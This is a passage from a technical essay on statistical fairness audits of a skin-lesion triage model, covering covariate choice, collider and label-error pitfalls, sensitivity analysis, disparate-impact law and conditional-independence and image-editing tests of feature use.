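When Z includes sharpness, the model satisfies conditional independence, but its average score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 for lighter-skinned patients and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 for darker-skinned patients.

Lesion size and image sharpness play the same role in the diagrams, but a large lesion is a medical reason to see a patient sooner, while a blurred photograph doesn't justify making a patient wait. The blur may come from a patient's old phone or from the app's focus and exposure working badly on dark skin, and the developer may have worsened its effect by training the model mostly on sharp images.

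The health service can address all of these. If it asked everyone with a blurred photograph to take another, and half of the new ones were sharp, the averages would become 0.78 and 0.70, and the gap would halve. The service chose to score blurred photographs instead of returning them, so it should be held responsible for the result, regardless of who made the camera. An audit of the service should therefore leave sharpness out of Z, although an audit of the model as a component could reasonably report that it treats equally sharp photographs alike.

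Including a variable that should not count as a justification leads to included-variable bias. The classic legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education for certain jobs, although it had little to do with performing them. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, build a simple model of the case. Employees without a diploma are never promoted, and those with one are promoted with probability equal to their experience, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the employees are Black, half have a diploma, and ρ is the correlation between the two.

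Among employees with the same experience and diploma status, promotion does not depend on race. When employees are matched only on experience, the average gap in promotion rates is ρ/2. If 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4, and the promotion rates are 15% and 35%. Adding the diploma to Z hides this gap of 20 percentage points from the audit, even though the diploma requirement caused it.

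### Colliders and selected patients

An auditor who tests equalized odds may have to use only patients who had a biopsy. If both the score and skin tone influence who has one, biopsy is a collider:

A → biopsy ← Ŷ.

The table shows an invented case in which all patients have the same Z. Patients whom the model flags usually have a biopsy. Among unflagged patients, those with lighter skin get a biopsy through another route, such as a private clinic, more often than those with darker skin.

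| | Lighter skin, both models | Darker skin, model R | Darker skin, model S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all patients | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Biopsy rate if flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Biopsy rate if not flagged | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged, among patients with a biopsy | 67% | 89% | 67% |

Model R flags both groups equally often, but among biopsied patients it appears to flag those with darker skin more often. Model S flags darker-skinned patients less than half as often as lighter-skinned ones, but the biopsied sample shows no gap. A larger sample of biopsied patients would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

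Selection causes this problem when the effect of the score on the biopsy rate differs between skin tones. If darker-skinned patients instead had biopsies at half the lighter-skinned rate whatever their score, for example at 40% and 20%, model R would still show no gap and model S would still show one.

An auditor who knows the biopsy rates can correct for them by weighting each patient by the inverse of their biopsy probability. Each unflagged darker-skinned patient in the sample then counts as ten, which recovers the true 20% for model S. This works only if the auditor has recorded everything that influences both selection and the variables in the test. Offering biopsies to a random sample of low-scoring patients would be more reliable.

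In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem at a bank that observes repayment only for loans it approved. They argue that an auditor must also decide which population the results should describe. An employer known for rejecting women may treat its few female applicants equally, because many other women know not to apply. An audit of the lesion service's users cannot show whether darker-skinned patients have stopped using it.

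Audits that begin with complaints also select cases. In *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021), two attributes that both influence whether someone flags a decision remain dependent among the flagged cases, whatever other attributes the analyst conditions on. If a low score and dark skin both make a complaint more likely, the complaints alone are a poor sample for testing whether score and skin tone are associated.

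An auditor can also add a collider to Z. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six equally educated people. The classifier predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. Two of the three white people live in A, but only one of the three Black people does, so the predictions differ by race overall but not within either suburb. Xu and colleagues treat suburb as a collider because race and salary both influence where people live. But suburb is also an input to the classifier, so it mediates the effect of race on the prediction, and the example resembles the one with sharpness.

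Xu and colleagues propose conditioning on the direct causes of the outcome, and if necessary on indirect causes, but never on its consequences. An auditor of the urgency score should therefore exclude anything determined after scoring, such as the appointment date. The rule relies on a causal diagram, which they assume regulatory policy supplies.

Excluding later events is not enough, because a variable from before the photograph can also be a collider. Suppose that half the patients in each group have lesions with irregular borders, which the model scores higher. In earlier years, clinics referred every patient with an irregular lesion but only lighter-skinned patients with a smooth one:

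A → earlier referral ← border → Ŷ.

Among patients with an earlier referral, half of those with lighter skin and all of those with darker skin have lesions with irregular borders. A model that responds only to borders passes the test if Z omits the referral, but adding the referral to Z makes the model appear to favour darker skin.

### Covariates and labels recorded with error

As in the earlier example with diameters measured by another model, random error in a covariate can cause a rejection by itself. The size of the resulting gap in scores depends on how much the groups differ on the true value. Suppose lesions average 9 mm on darker skin and 6 mm on lighter skin, and the score rises by 0.05 per millimetre. The measurement has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that true differences account for 80% of its variance within each group. If diameters and errors are normally distributed, two patients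 with the same measured diameter but different skin tones have true diameters that differ on average by

(1 − 0.8) × (9 − 6) = 0.6 mm,

which produces a gap of 0.03 in their scores. Averaging two independent measurements would raise the reliability to 0.89 and reduce the gap to 0.017.

If Z is the true label, errors in the label can reverse the test's result. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer, and the records wrongly list a quarter of the cancers on darker skin as benign. A perfect model flags all 200 cancers in each group. It has then flagged 50 of the 850 lesions recorded as benign on darker skin and none of the 800 on lighter skin, so a test of equalized odds can reject it. A model that reproduces the records exactly passes, although it misses 50 cancers. *No Fair Lunch* warns that evaluations are hard to interpret when groups are labeled by different criteria,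 because there is no reliable ground truth.

Jones and Glocker tested whether networks learn such errors. They took eleven pairs of a medical image dataset and an attribute, changed 25% of the positive training labels in one group to negative, and tested the networks on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier predicted the group from the images with an area under the curve (AUC) below 0.9. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. In these cases, the networks mostly overcame the faulty labels by learning from the correctly labelled group. Where the group was easier to predict, networks could learn the faulty labels as a separate rule for that group.

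Skin type in the Fitzpatrick17k dataset had an AUC of 0.89, just below this range, so a skin-lesion model may recover from some label errors, but the margin is small. An audit using equally faulty labels would tend to reject networks that had recovered from the errors and pass those that had learned them. The auditor should therefore have pathologists re-examine a sample of biopsies from each group without knowing the original diagnosis.

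Fawkes and colleagues found faulty or poorly defined labels in 69% of 14 standard fairness datasets. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census income data, they calculated the largest violation that label errors and missing people could conceal. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, this bound reached the maximum possible value. This is a worst case, but it means the data alone could not rule out an extreme violation. Demographic parity was more robust, as expected, because it does not use the label.

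### Why adding covariates is not a safe default

Adding covariates for fear of omitting one is risky, because each addition can reduce the test's power, hide a disparity that operates through a mediator, or create an association by conditioning on a collider.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of the work by Jung and colleagues, shows how much the choice of covariates can matter. It covers 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to white pedestrians.

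| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All information recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for all the information removed much of the apparent disparity. That information included "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk alone increased the disparity because, among the pedestrians police stopped, white people were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

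This method, risk-adjusted regression, uses all the covariates to predict the outcome that the decision is meant to address, then conditions only on that prediction. A covariate affects the prediction only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome. In the lesion audit, Z would be the estimated probability of cancer. If sharpness did not predict cancer, it would drop out of Z, and the test could detect the gap of 0.16. Conditioning on a single covariate also makes the kernel regressions much easier.

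The approach requires the auditor to estimate risk from patients with biopsies, who may differ from those without. It also assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for a different score, although a dermatologist might want to see a fast-growing cancer sooner than a slow one. Adding covariates to account for such differences can bring back included-variable bias.

No test on the same data can establish that Z is adequate. The diagrams A ← V → Ŷ and A → V → Ŷ imply the same independences, so data on these three variables cannot distinguish a common cause from a mediator without further assumptions. Jones and Glocker note more generally that opposing causal models can fit any dataset equally well yet lead to different conclusions about whether a given fairness metric is appropriate. Even an auditor who knew the correct diagram would have to decide whether blur is an acceptable reason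 for a lower score.

A pass is also not evidence that the auditor chose the right covariates. Ten optional covariates allow 1,024 conditioning sets, and an auditor who tries enough of them will probably find one with which the model passes. The auditor should fix Z, and any alternatives, before seeing the scores.

### Sensitivity to unmeasured covariates

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded covariate would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the audit finds that darker-skinned patients score 0.06 lower at the same Z, and the developer replies that some unrecorded medical feature U explains the gap. If U is either present or absent and adds a fixed amount to the score, the gap it produces is

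(effect of U on the score) × (difference in how common U is between the groups).

To explain the disparity, an unrecorded feature that raises the score by 0.2 would have to be 30 percentage points more common among lighter-skinned patients with the same Z. A doctor can judge whether such a feature exists. An unrecorded feature can also hide a disparity, so a model that passes the test needs the same analysis.

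The police study considered an unrecorded factor that could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even with such a factor, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians at the same risk. The researchers could not estimate the factor's true strength from the data, so to choose the limit, they deleted 20 recorded variables from simulated data and checked that a limit of three was enough to cover the true disparity. An auditor could similarly remove diameter from Z, see how much the gap changes, and ask whether any missing covariate is likely to matter more than diameter.

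Jung and colleagues later replaced the assumptions about a specific factor with a single number, the average absolute error in the estimated risks. Their method finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that error. It also requires the average risk among searched people in each group to match the share of them who had weapons. In the lesion audit, the average risk among patients with biopsies in each group would have to match their cancer rate.

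Similar methods exist for causal measures of fairness. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) shows how to find the largest effect an unmeasured common cause could have on a predictor designed to be fair. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026), a finding of non-compliance held at every strength of confounding on the chosen scale, with a lower confidence limit of about 0.21 against a threshold of 0.05. This result is persuasive only if there is good reason to think real confounding is no stronger than the scale allows.

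These methods do not produce a p-value for the KCI test, but an auditor could adapt the idea by simulation. The auditor would draw an artificial U for each patient, with probabilities that depend on skin tone and score, add it to Z and run the test again. If the test stopped rejecting only when U was implausibly strong, an omitted covariate would be a poor explanation for the original rejection.

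### Competing views of legitimacy

One view is that a covariate is legitimate if the decision needs it to achieve its purpose. Employers call this business necessity, and the medical equivalent is clinical necessity. A dermatologist who triaged patients in person would consider lesion size but not camera quality. This criterion is hard to apply because nearly every covariate is at least weakly informative, as Jung and colleagues note. Even the diploma in the *Griggs* case probably predicted job performance slightly, so someone must decide how much predictive value is enough to justify a given disparity.

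Causal accounts instead classify the paths from A to Ŷ as permissible or not. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* uses a definition in which the protected attribute may influence the output only through "admissible" attributes. With Z as the admissible set, the requirement is that

P(Ŷ | do(A = a), do(Z = z))

is the same for every a, where "do" means setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. Because nobody selects patients by their value of Z, a collider in Z does not create a spurious association.

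Jones and Glocker would have a domain expert judge whether each path in the causal diagram is fair. They consider the fairest model to be the one that would perform best if the unfair paths did not exist. This approach explains why size and sharpness may deserve different treatment, but it requires a credible diagram and still depends on the expert's judgement. Jung and colleagues add that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to rigorously define the causal effect of a largely immutable trait such as race.

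Critics of both views object that conditioning can make the effects of past injustice look legitimate. Ritov and colleagues point out that including an attribute in Z permits the model to discriminate on it. Insurers have cited accident risk to justify higher prices in minority neighbourhoods, but consumer advocates suspect them of using postcode to get around bans on racial pricing. An institution can also create the difference it later uses to justify its decisions. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges some groups higher interest, which makes them less likely to repay, and then uses repayment records to decide who gets a loan.

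In the lesion audit, this could happen with ink marks on skin. Doctors sometimes draw around a suspicious lesion, so a model may learn to give marked lesions higher scores. The marks predict cancer, so on the necessity view they might belong in Z. But patients who have had less access to doctors have fewer marks, and a model that relied on them would again put these patients at the back of the queue.

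The objection does not justify removing every covariate that injustice has affected, because that would often leave Z empty and turn the audit into a test of demographic parity. If darker-skinned patients arrive with larger lesions because they had to wait longer for care, a model could satisfy demographic parity only by ignoring some of that extra urgency. Size and ink marks can both reflect unequal access to care, but scoring by size helps compensate for it, while scoring by ink marks repeats it. If a covariate is disputed, the auditor should report the result with and without it. For sharpness, the auditor would report a gap of zero among equally sharp photographs and 0.16 among all patients.

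### Justified differences in EU and US law

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare, prohibits indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. A health service that could easily ask for a second photograph would struggle to show that it needs to give blurred photographs low scores.

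Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act sets a three-step test for disparate impact in employment, meaning a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The choice of Z corresponds mainly to the second step. A conditional independence test does not address the third step, where a request for a sharper photograph would be relevant.

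The statute does not define business necessity. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. On that reading, almost any predictive covariate could go into Z. But the law firm Ogletree notes that the opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision and does not change Title VII. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact*, courts, private plaintiffs and state regulators can still use disparate-impact law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

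For patients, the more relevant law is Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced the same change in July 2026, effective immediately according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. An unintentional disparity in urgency scores would therefore no longer violate HHS's Title VI regulations, even if the service had no medical justification for it. State law may still apply, and Jung and colleagues list Illinois and California as having broader disparate-impact laws.

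## Whether a detected dependence shows that the model uses the attribute

A rejection by the kernel test does not by itself establish that the model uses skin tone, even if the regressions are accurate and the auditor can defend the choice of Z. Many readers of the audit will still draw that conclusion. A research group in Jena, Germany, has argued that a rejection does establish use when the conditioning set is the true label Y, and has applied the argument to skin-lesion classifiers.

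### Training and prediction as a causal model

*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) describes machine learning as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and some independent noise. The true label Y influences what a new photograph shows, including the feature A that the auditor is studying and every feature unrelated to A. Y also influences the training set, which training turns into the network's weights. The network combines these weights with some features of the new photograph to produce its prediction Ŷ, and the auditor wants to know whether A is one of those features.

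The argument that a detected dependence shows use of the attribute relies on a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction Ŷ cannot cause the attribute A, because the photograph exists before the network scores it. The only common cause in the causal model is the true label Y, and conditioning on Y removes its influence. If Ŷ and A are still dependent given Y, the only remaining explanation is that A causes Ŷ. The null hypothesis, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, is the same as equalized odds, but under this argument rejecting it counts as evidence about how the network works.

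They illustrate the argument with small images of a box or a cross, adding independent random noise to every pixel. Seven patterns of 2 × 3 pixels occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to distinguish the classes. Their network had a single filter of that size and could therefore learn only one pattern. After training on 10,000 images, it classified every test image correctly.

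| Pattern | Squared correlation with the output | p-value given the class |
|---|---|---|
| The one that matches the network's filter | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The six others | 0.978 to 0.985 | 0.384 to 0.980 |

Plain correlation cannot identify which of the seven patterns the filter detects, because the class determines both the output and the presence of all seven. Within a class, only the noise varies, and the output shares its noise with the pattern that the filter detects.

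The method also gave a plausible result for a network that recognises 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs. The network's developers had flipped training images left to right at random, which should keep its output from depending on which side an object is on. Reimers and colleagues found that whether an object was in the left or right half of the image mattered for 1 kind of object, and whether it was in the top or bottom half mattered for 25.

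### The skin-lesion study

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) applied the method to two successful designs for classifying skin lesions. For the first, by Perez and colleagues, they trained three types of network to recognise melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They pooled each network's predictions over 26 or 64 altered copies of a photograph, using the average or the maximum, which gave nine melanoma outputs and six keratosis outputs. Gessert and colleagues won a 2019 competition with the second design. Reimers and colleagues trained a smaller version of it, an ensemble of five networks with eight outputs, one per diagnosis.

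They conditioned on the diagnosis and ran three tests at the 1% level:

- Partial correlation, which detects linear dependence.
- The fast conditional independence test (FCIT), which checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other.
- HSIC, the kernel measure of plain independence, applied to what remained of the output and the feature after subtracting the average for each diagnosis.

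The table gives the number of outputs for which each feature counted as used, meaning that at least two tests rejected conditional independence. Most of the tests used the 10,015 photographs in HAM10000, but HSIC used a random 1,000 because it needs a lot of computation. Asymmetry, border and lesion colour are signs that dermatologists look for, while the other four features are potential biases.

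| Feature | Melanoma outputs (9) | Keratosis outputs (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Lesion colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The researchers therefore counted age as used for 20 of the 23 outputs and skin colour for 14. They called these findings worrying and said that more work was needed before anyone used such classifiers for diagnosis.

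The verdicts are less stable than they appear in the table. In 2020, Reimers and colleagues had tested Perez and colleagues' design for its use of lesion symmetry and reached the opposite conclusion, that the classifier used symmetry to identify keratosis (p = 0.022) but not melanoma (p = 0.632). That experiment used different photographs, a 5% level and a single test, RCoT. The ensemble's results are open to doubt for a different reason. Its training data included HAM10000, so the tests describe its behaviour on photographs it had already learned from.

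### Alarms for features that should not matter

As a check, Reimers and colleagues tested four features that they expected to carry little or no useful information. These were the angle of the lesion in the photograph, its symmetry about a random axis, the photograph's number in the public archive, and the digit that a handwriting recogniser assigned to the lesion's outline. The table shows the number of rejections among the 23 outputs.

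| Feature | HSIC | FCIT | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetry about a random axis | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Image number | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Digit assigned to the outline | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 92 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers report that the majority vote found use in only 2 of the 92 combinations, both involving the image number. Their detailed results contain a third, in which FCIT and HSIC both rejected for random symmetry and the ensemble's output for vascular lesions. HSIC, the kernel test, rejected much more often than the majority vote did, in 12 combinations (13%). A 1% false alarm rate would produce about one rejection.

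The 12 alarms are not independent. Three of the five alarms for random symmetry came from the same type of network, trained for melanoma, with its predictions pooled in three ways. If outputs that differ only in pooling come from the same network, counting each network once per feature leaves 8 alarms, still far more than one.

Some of these alarms may be correct. The archive numbers images from the same source consecutively, so an image's number indicates which clinic or study supplied it, and therefore the camera and the kind of patient. Pavlak and colleagues had found that networks could easily detect the source of HAM10000 images. HSIC still rejected in 7 of 69 cases without the image number, but a round lesion is symmetric about any axis, and a handwriting recogniser may assign different digits to round and elongated outlines. Both features therefore carry information about shape, which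 a classifier could reasonably use.

Only the angle is clearly irrelevant, and HSIC never rejected for it in 23 tests. This is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. Even if the rate were 10%, 23 independent tests would all fail to reject about 9% of the time, and these tests are not independent.

### Why subtracting class averages is not enough

The study's method of conditioning on the diagnosis could also have caused false alarms. Subtracting the average for each diagnosis removes differences in average between diagnoses but leaves differences in spread. The researchers then set the threshold by shuffling all the residuals together, regardless of diagnosis.

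Suppose half the patients have benign lesions and half have malignant ones. The residuals of both the score and the feature have a standard deviation of 1 for benign lesions and 3 for malignant ones. Within each diagnosis, score and feature are independent. In the pooled data, however, the squared residuals have a correlation of 0.16, for the same reason as in Shah and Peters's example with Z·N₁ and Z·N₂. With 1,000 cases, a correlation test on the squares would reject nearly every time at the 1% level. HSIC can also detect such patterns, although the study's wide kernel would have made it less sensitive to them. Even partial correlation would raise false alarms about 4% of the time instead of 1%.

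Such differences in spread are plausible, since a good classifier may give nearly all benign moles a score close to zero while its scores for melanomas vary widely. In the study, when the feature was the number of dermoscopic structures, such as streaks and globules, HSIC rejected for 20 of the 23 outputs but partial correlation rejected for only 4. Reimers and colleagues inferred that lesions with many structures are harder to classify without looking more like any particular diagnosis. But unequal spreads across diagnoses could produce the same pattern even if the structures had no effect on the score within any diagnosis.

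Shuffling within each diagnosis avoids this problem. A later study, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2022), did this with a conditional version of the kernel test.

### Features that vary together

Even a perfectly calibrated test would not justify the causal conclusion, because the argument assumes that Y is the only link between A and the other features of the image. This assumption is nearly true by design in the box-and-cross example. Reimers and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that features with a human meaning are not independent in this way. For example, the length of a lesion's border contains information about its area.

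Protected attributes are especially likely to violate the assumption, because people who differ in them also tend to differ in many other ways. Melanomas occur more often on the trunk in men and on the legs in women, so the output of a network that responds to body site will vary with the patient's sex. The clinic's old camera in the earlier example can link the score to skin tone in the same way. Conditioning on the diagnosis removes neither association.

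Lighting is a particular problem in the skin-lesion study. According to its supplement, Reimers and colleagues measured skin colour from a 10 × 10 pixel square in the top left corner of each photograph, using the main direction in which those pixels' colours varied. Low values along this direction tended to go with light skin, but the flash, the exposure and the camera's colour balance also affect these pixels.

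A small dependence of this kind is easy to detect. Suppose a model ignores skin tone but responds to brightness. If, among patients with the same diagnosis, brightness has a correlation of 0.4 with measured tone and 0.5 with the score, then tone and score have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. About 290 photographs are enough to detect this correlation at the 1% level with 80% power, and the study had thousands.

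The label can also be too coarse for conditioning on it to remove the influence of the signal that determines it. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, use dependence given the label as a penalty during training. They prove, for linear relationships, that an ideal classifier satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. The proof assumes that the label is proportional to the signal, so fixing the label fixes the signal. A diagnosis is coarser, and the signal can still vary among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose severity is normally distributed, Y records only whether it is above average, and skin tone has a correlation of 0.5 with severity because of late referral. A model whose score equals severity does not use skin tone, yet within each diagnosis its score has a correlation of 0.33 with skin tone.

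They also state that their account of bias covers only features whose link with the label is an accident of the training data, so it does not apply when the attribute influences the label in the real world. Their example is a system that predicts absence from work, where sex influences the outcome through pregnancy. They note that many problems in algorithmic fairness are similar.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a condition under which rejecting conditional independence supports a causal conclusion. An output is counterfactually invariant if changing the attribute would not change any individual's output. They prove that such an output is independent of the attribute given any valid adjustment set, a set of variables that lets an analyst calculate the attribute's effect from observed data. A set is valid if it blocks every non-causal path between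 the attribute and the output and contains no consequences of the variables through which the attribute acts. If the test correctly rejects independence given such a set, the attribute affects at least some people's outputs.

The true label Y is often unsuitable as a conditioning variable for establishing an effect of the attribute. Lighter skin raises the risk of melanoma, so skin tone affects the photograph and the score partly through Y. A better conditioning set might contain hospital and camera, if the auditor has recorded them, but an unrecorded common cause would still undermine the conclusion. The effect also includes everything that follows from having a different skin tone, such as a later referral and a larger lesion. Skin tone can therefore affect the score in this sense even if the model ignores tone in the photograph.

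### Networks during training

In later work, the Jena group is more cautious about what the method detects. Penzel and colleagues say that it can establish whether information contained in a feature reaches the prediction, but not whether changing the feature would change the prediction. An auditor can reasonably say that a model uses skin tone in this weaker sense if its score contains information about tone beyond what the diagnosis provides. But a model that responds only to lighting might also meet that description.

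The method was applied repeatedly while networks were being trained. In the first experiment, each case consisted of 100 independent numbers, only two of which mattered for the classification. At the start, the majority of three tests indicated that the network used 26 of the numbers, but after 45 rounds of training only the two relevant ones remained. The features in this experiment are independent, as the method assumes, and the method gives the right answer.

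The results are harder to interpret for networks trained on more than 33,000 photographs of melanomas and moles. The researchers trained one network from random weights and another from weights learned on everyday photographs, and tested the same twelve features as in 2021 after every batch of training images. The pretrained network responded to a quarter of the features before it was trained on any lesions. After about 200 batches, both networks used roughly 60% of the features, and by the end both used age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches. The pretrained network relied more on irregular borders, while the one trained from random weights relied more on dermoscopic structures. A second network trained from random weights gave very similar results to the first, so the difference probably came from the pretraining. Auditing one network may therefore give little information about another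 trained on the same photographs.

Both networks also used the image number, although the number does not appear in the photographs. According to the researchers, this is because the number is a proxy for the dataset each photograph came from.

Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, found a similar case outside medicine. Their classifier predicted from drone photographs whether cauliflowers were ready for harvest. The tests indicated that it used the recording date, the average brightness and the diameter of the cauliflower's head. Date and brightness were related because the weather differed between the four recording days. The head is usually hidden from the camera by leaves, so the network must have inferred its diameter from something visible, but the tests cannot determine what that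 was.

### Editing the photograph

A more direct test of whether a model uses skin tone is to change the tone in a photograph and run the model again on this counterfactual image. If the model is deterministic, any change in its output must come from the edit. This avoids the problem of common causes, because the hospital, the patient and the diagnosis stay the same.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, moved to this approach partly because conditional independence tests give only a yes or a no. They use a generative model that edits photographs according to written instructions, with adjustable strength. Increasing the strength step by step produces a series of images, such as a dog whose fur gradually darkens. They measure the average size of the change in the classifier's output per step,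 so 0.01 means one percentage point.

One test used three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. In the main example, darkening a dog's fur reversed the predictions of both biased networks but not of the ordinary one, while darkening the background didn't reverse any of the three predictions.

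The measure itself separated the networks less clearly. For fur colour, it was 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for the biased ones. All the effects were statistically significant, including a background effect of 0.00006. A network's output responds slightly to almost any change in its input, so an auditor who edits photographs should report the size and direction of the effect and whether it changes a decision.

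In the archive of skin-lesion photographs, every image with a coloured patch shows a benign lesion. A test that conditions on the diagnosis therefore cannot compare melanomas with and without patches. All its evidence comes from benign lesions, and among these a patch may simply indicate that the photograph came from one large study of moles in children.

Penzel and Denzler created the missing cases by blending patches into ten photographs of melanomas. They compared networks trained on data in which half the moles had patches with networks trained on data without any. Across four types of network, the patches had between 9 and about 500 times as much effect on the networks trained with patches. On average, they changed the prediction of one of these networks, a ResNet18, from melanoma to benign. The conditional test had indicated an association with patches, but it could not have shown that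 a patch would make a network miss a cancer.

The effect of editing one photograph may not represent the model's general behaviour. In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler changed the hair colour in a photograph of a young person after each round of training and measured the effect on networks that classify people as young or old. For one type of network, the effect rose and fell sharply between rounds, even though the network classified the original photograph correctly every time. An auditor should therefore edit many photographs from each group of patients.

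Edits can also fail to isolate the attribute. A generative model learns from photographs in which skin tone varies together with lighting, hair and background, so it may change those too when it edits skin tone. Penzel and Denzler accept that data without interventions cannot, in general, guarantee a correct edit, and they recommend inspecting the images. Inspection will catch a changed hairstyle but may miss a slight blurring of the lesion's border that affects the classifier. A useful control is to process photographs with the same software while leaving the tone unchanged, since any change in the scores must then come from the software.

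An editor cannot change some features of an image without changing others. Reimers and colleagues made this objection in 2020, using the symmetry of a lesion as their example. There are infinitely many ways to make a lesion less symmetric, and they change its area, average colour and border by different amounts. Skin tone presents the same problem. If an editor darkens the skin around a mole but not the mole, the contrast falls, and so does the score from a model that relies on contrast. If the editor also darkens the mole to preserve the contrast, the score stays the same. The results differ because each edit is based on a different definition of a change in skin tone, so the auditor should ask a dermatologist which edit is more realistic.

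Physical interventions do not require generative software. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable to measure how orientation affected a classifier. An auditor could photograph the same lesion with several cameras or in different light, but could not vary skin tone in a comparable way.

An edit also misses disparities that arise through other features. Changing only the tone would not reveal the disadvantage from blurred photographs described earlier, but the conditional test can detect it if Z omits sharpness.

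### Models that use the attribute and still pass

A model can use an attribute and still satisfy conditional independence if the attribute's effects on different people cancel out. Fawkes and Evans give an example in which the attribute and the output each have two values, and no other variable influences both. When their calculation is applied to the lesion model, there are four possible kinds of patient. The table shows two possible populations, in both of which the model flags 20% of each skin-tone group.

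| Kind of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged, whatever the skin tone | 80% | 60% |
| Always flagged, whatever the skin tone | 20% | 0% |
| Flagged only with darker skin | 0% | 20% |
| Flagged only with lighter skin | 0% | 20% |

Skin tone affects no patient's result in the first population, while in the second a different skin tone would change the result for 40% of patients. The observed data look the same in both, so no independence test can tell them apart at any sample size. If the model flagged half of each group, the share of patients affected could be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that independence conditions place no limit on this share.

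A pass can be useful when the auditor wants to establish that the distributions are equal, but it cannot support a claim that the model ignores skin tone.

Training a model to be fair can create this kind of cancellation. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of celebrities' faces with a penalty for violating demographic parity. A network could reduce the penalty by discarding information about gender, or by detecting gender and compensating for it. The researchers measured how accurately a simple classifier could recover a protected attribute from the network's last layer. Stronger penalties were associated with more accurate recovery in 71 of 72 experiments. For networks that predicted whether a face was labelled attractive, the accuracy for gender reached 98%.

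To estimate how much gender mattered to the decisions, they approximated each network by a weighted sum of two outputs, one for the original task and one for gender. They then replaced each person's gender output with the typical value for the other gender. With the strongest penalties, this changed up to about 30% of the decisions about attractiveness. Retraining a network from a different random start changed only about 7%, so chance variation between networks does not explain the larger figure. For networks that predicted smiling, the parity gap had hardly narrowed, and replacing the gender output changed few decisions.

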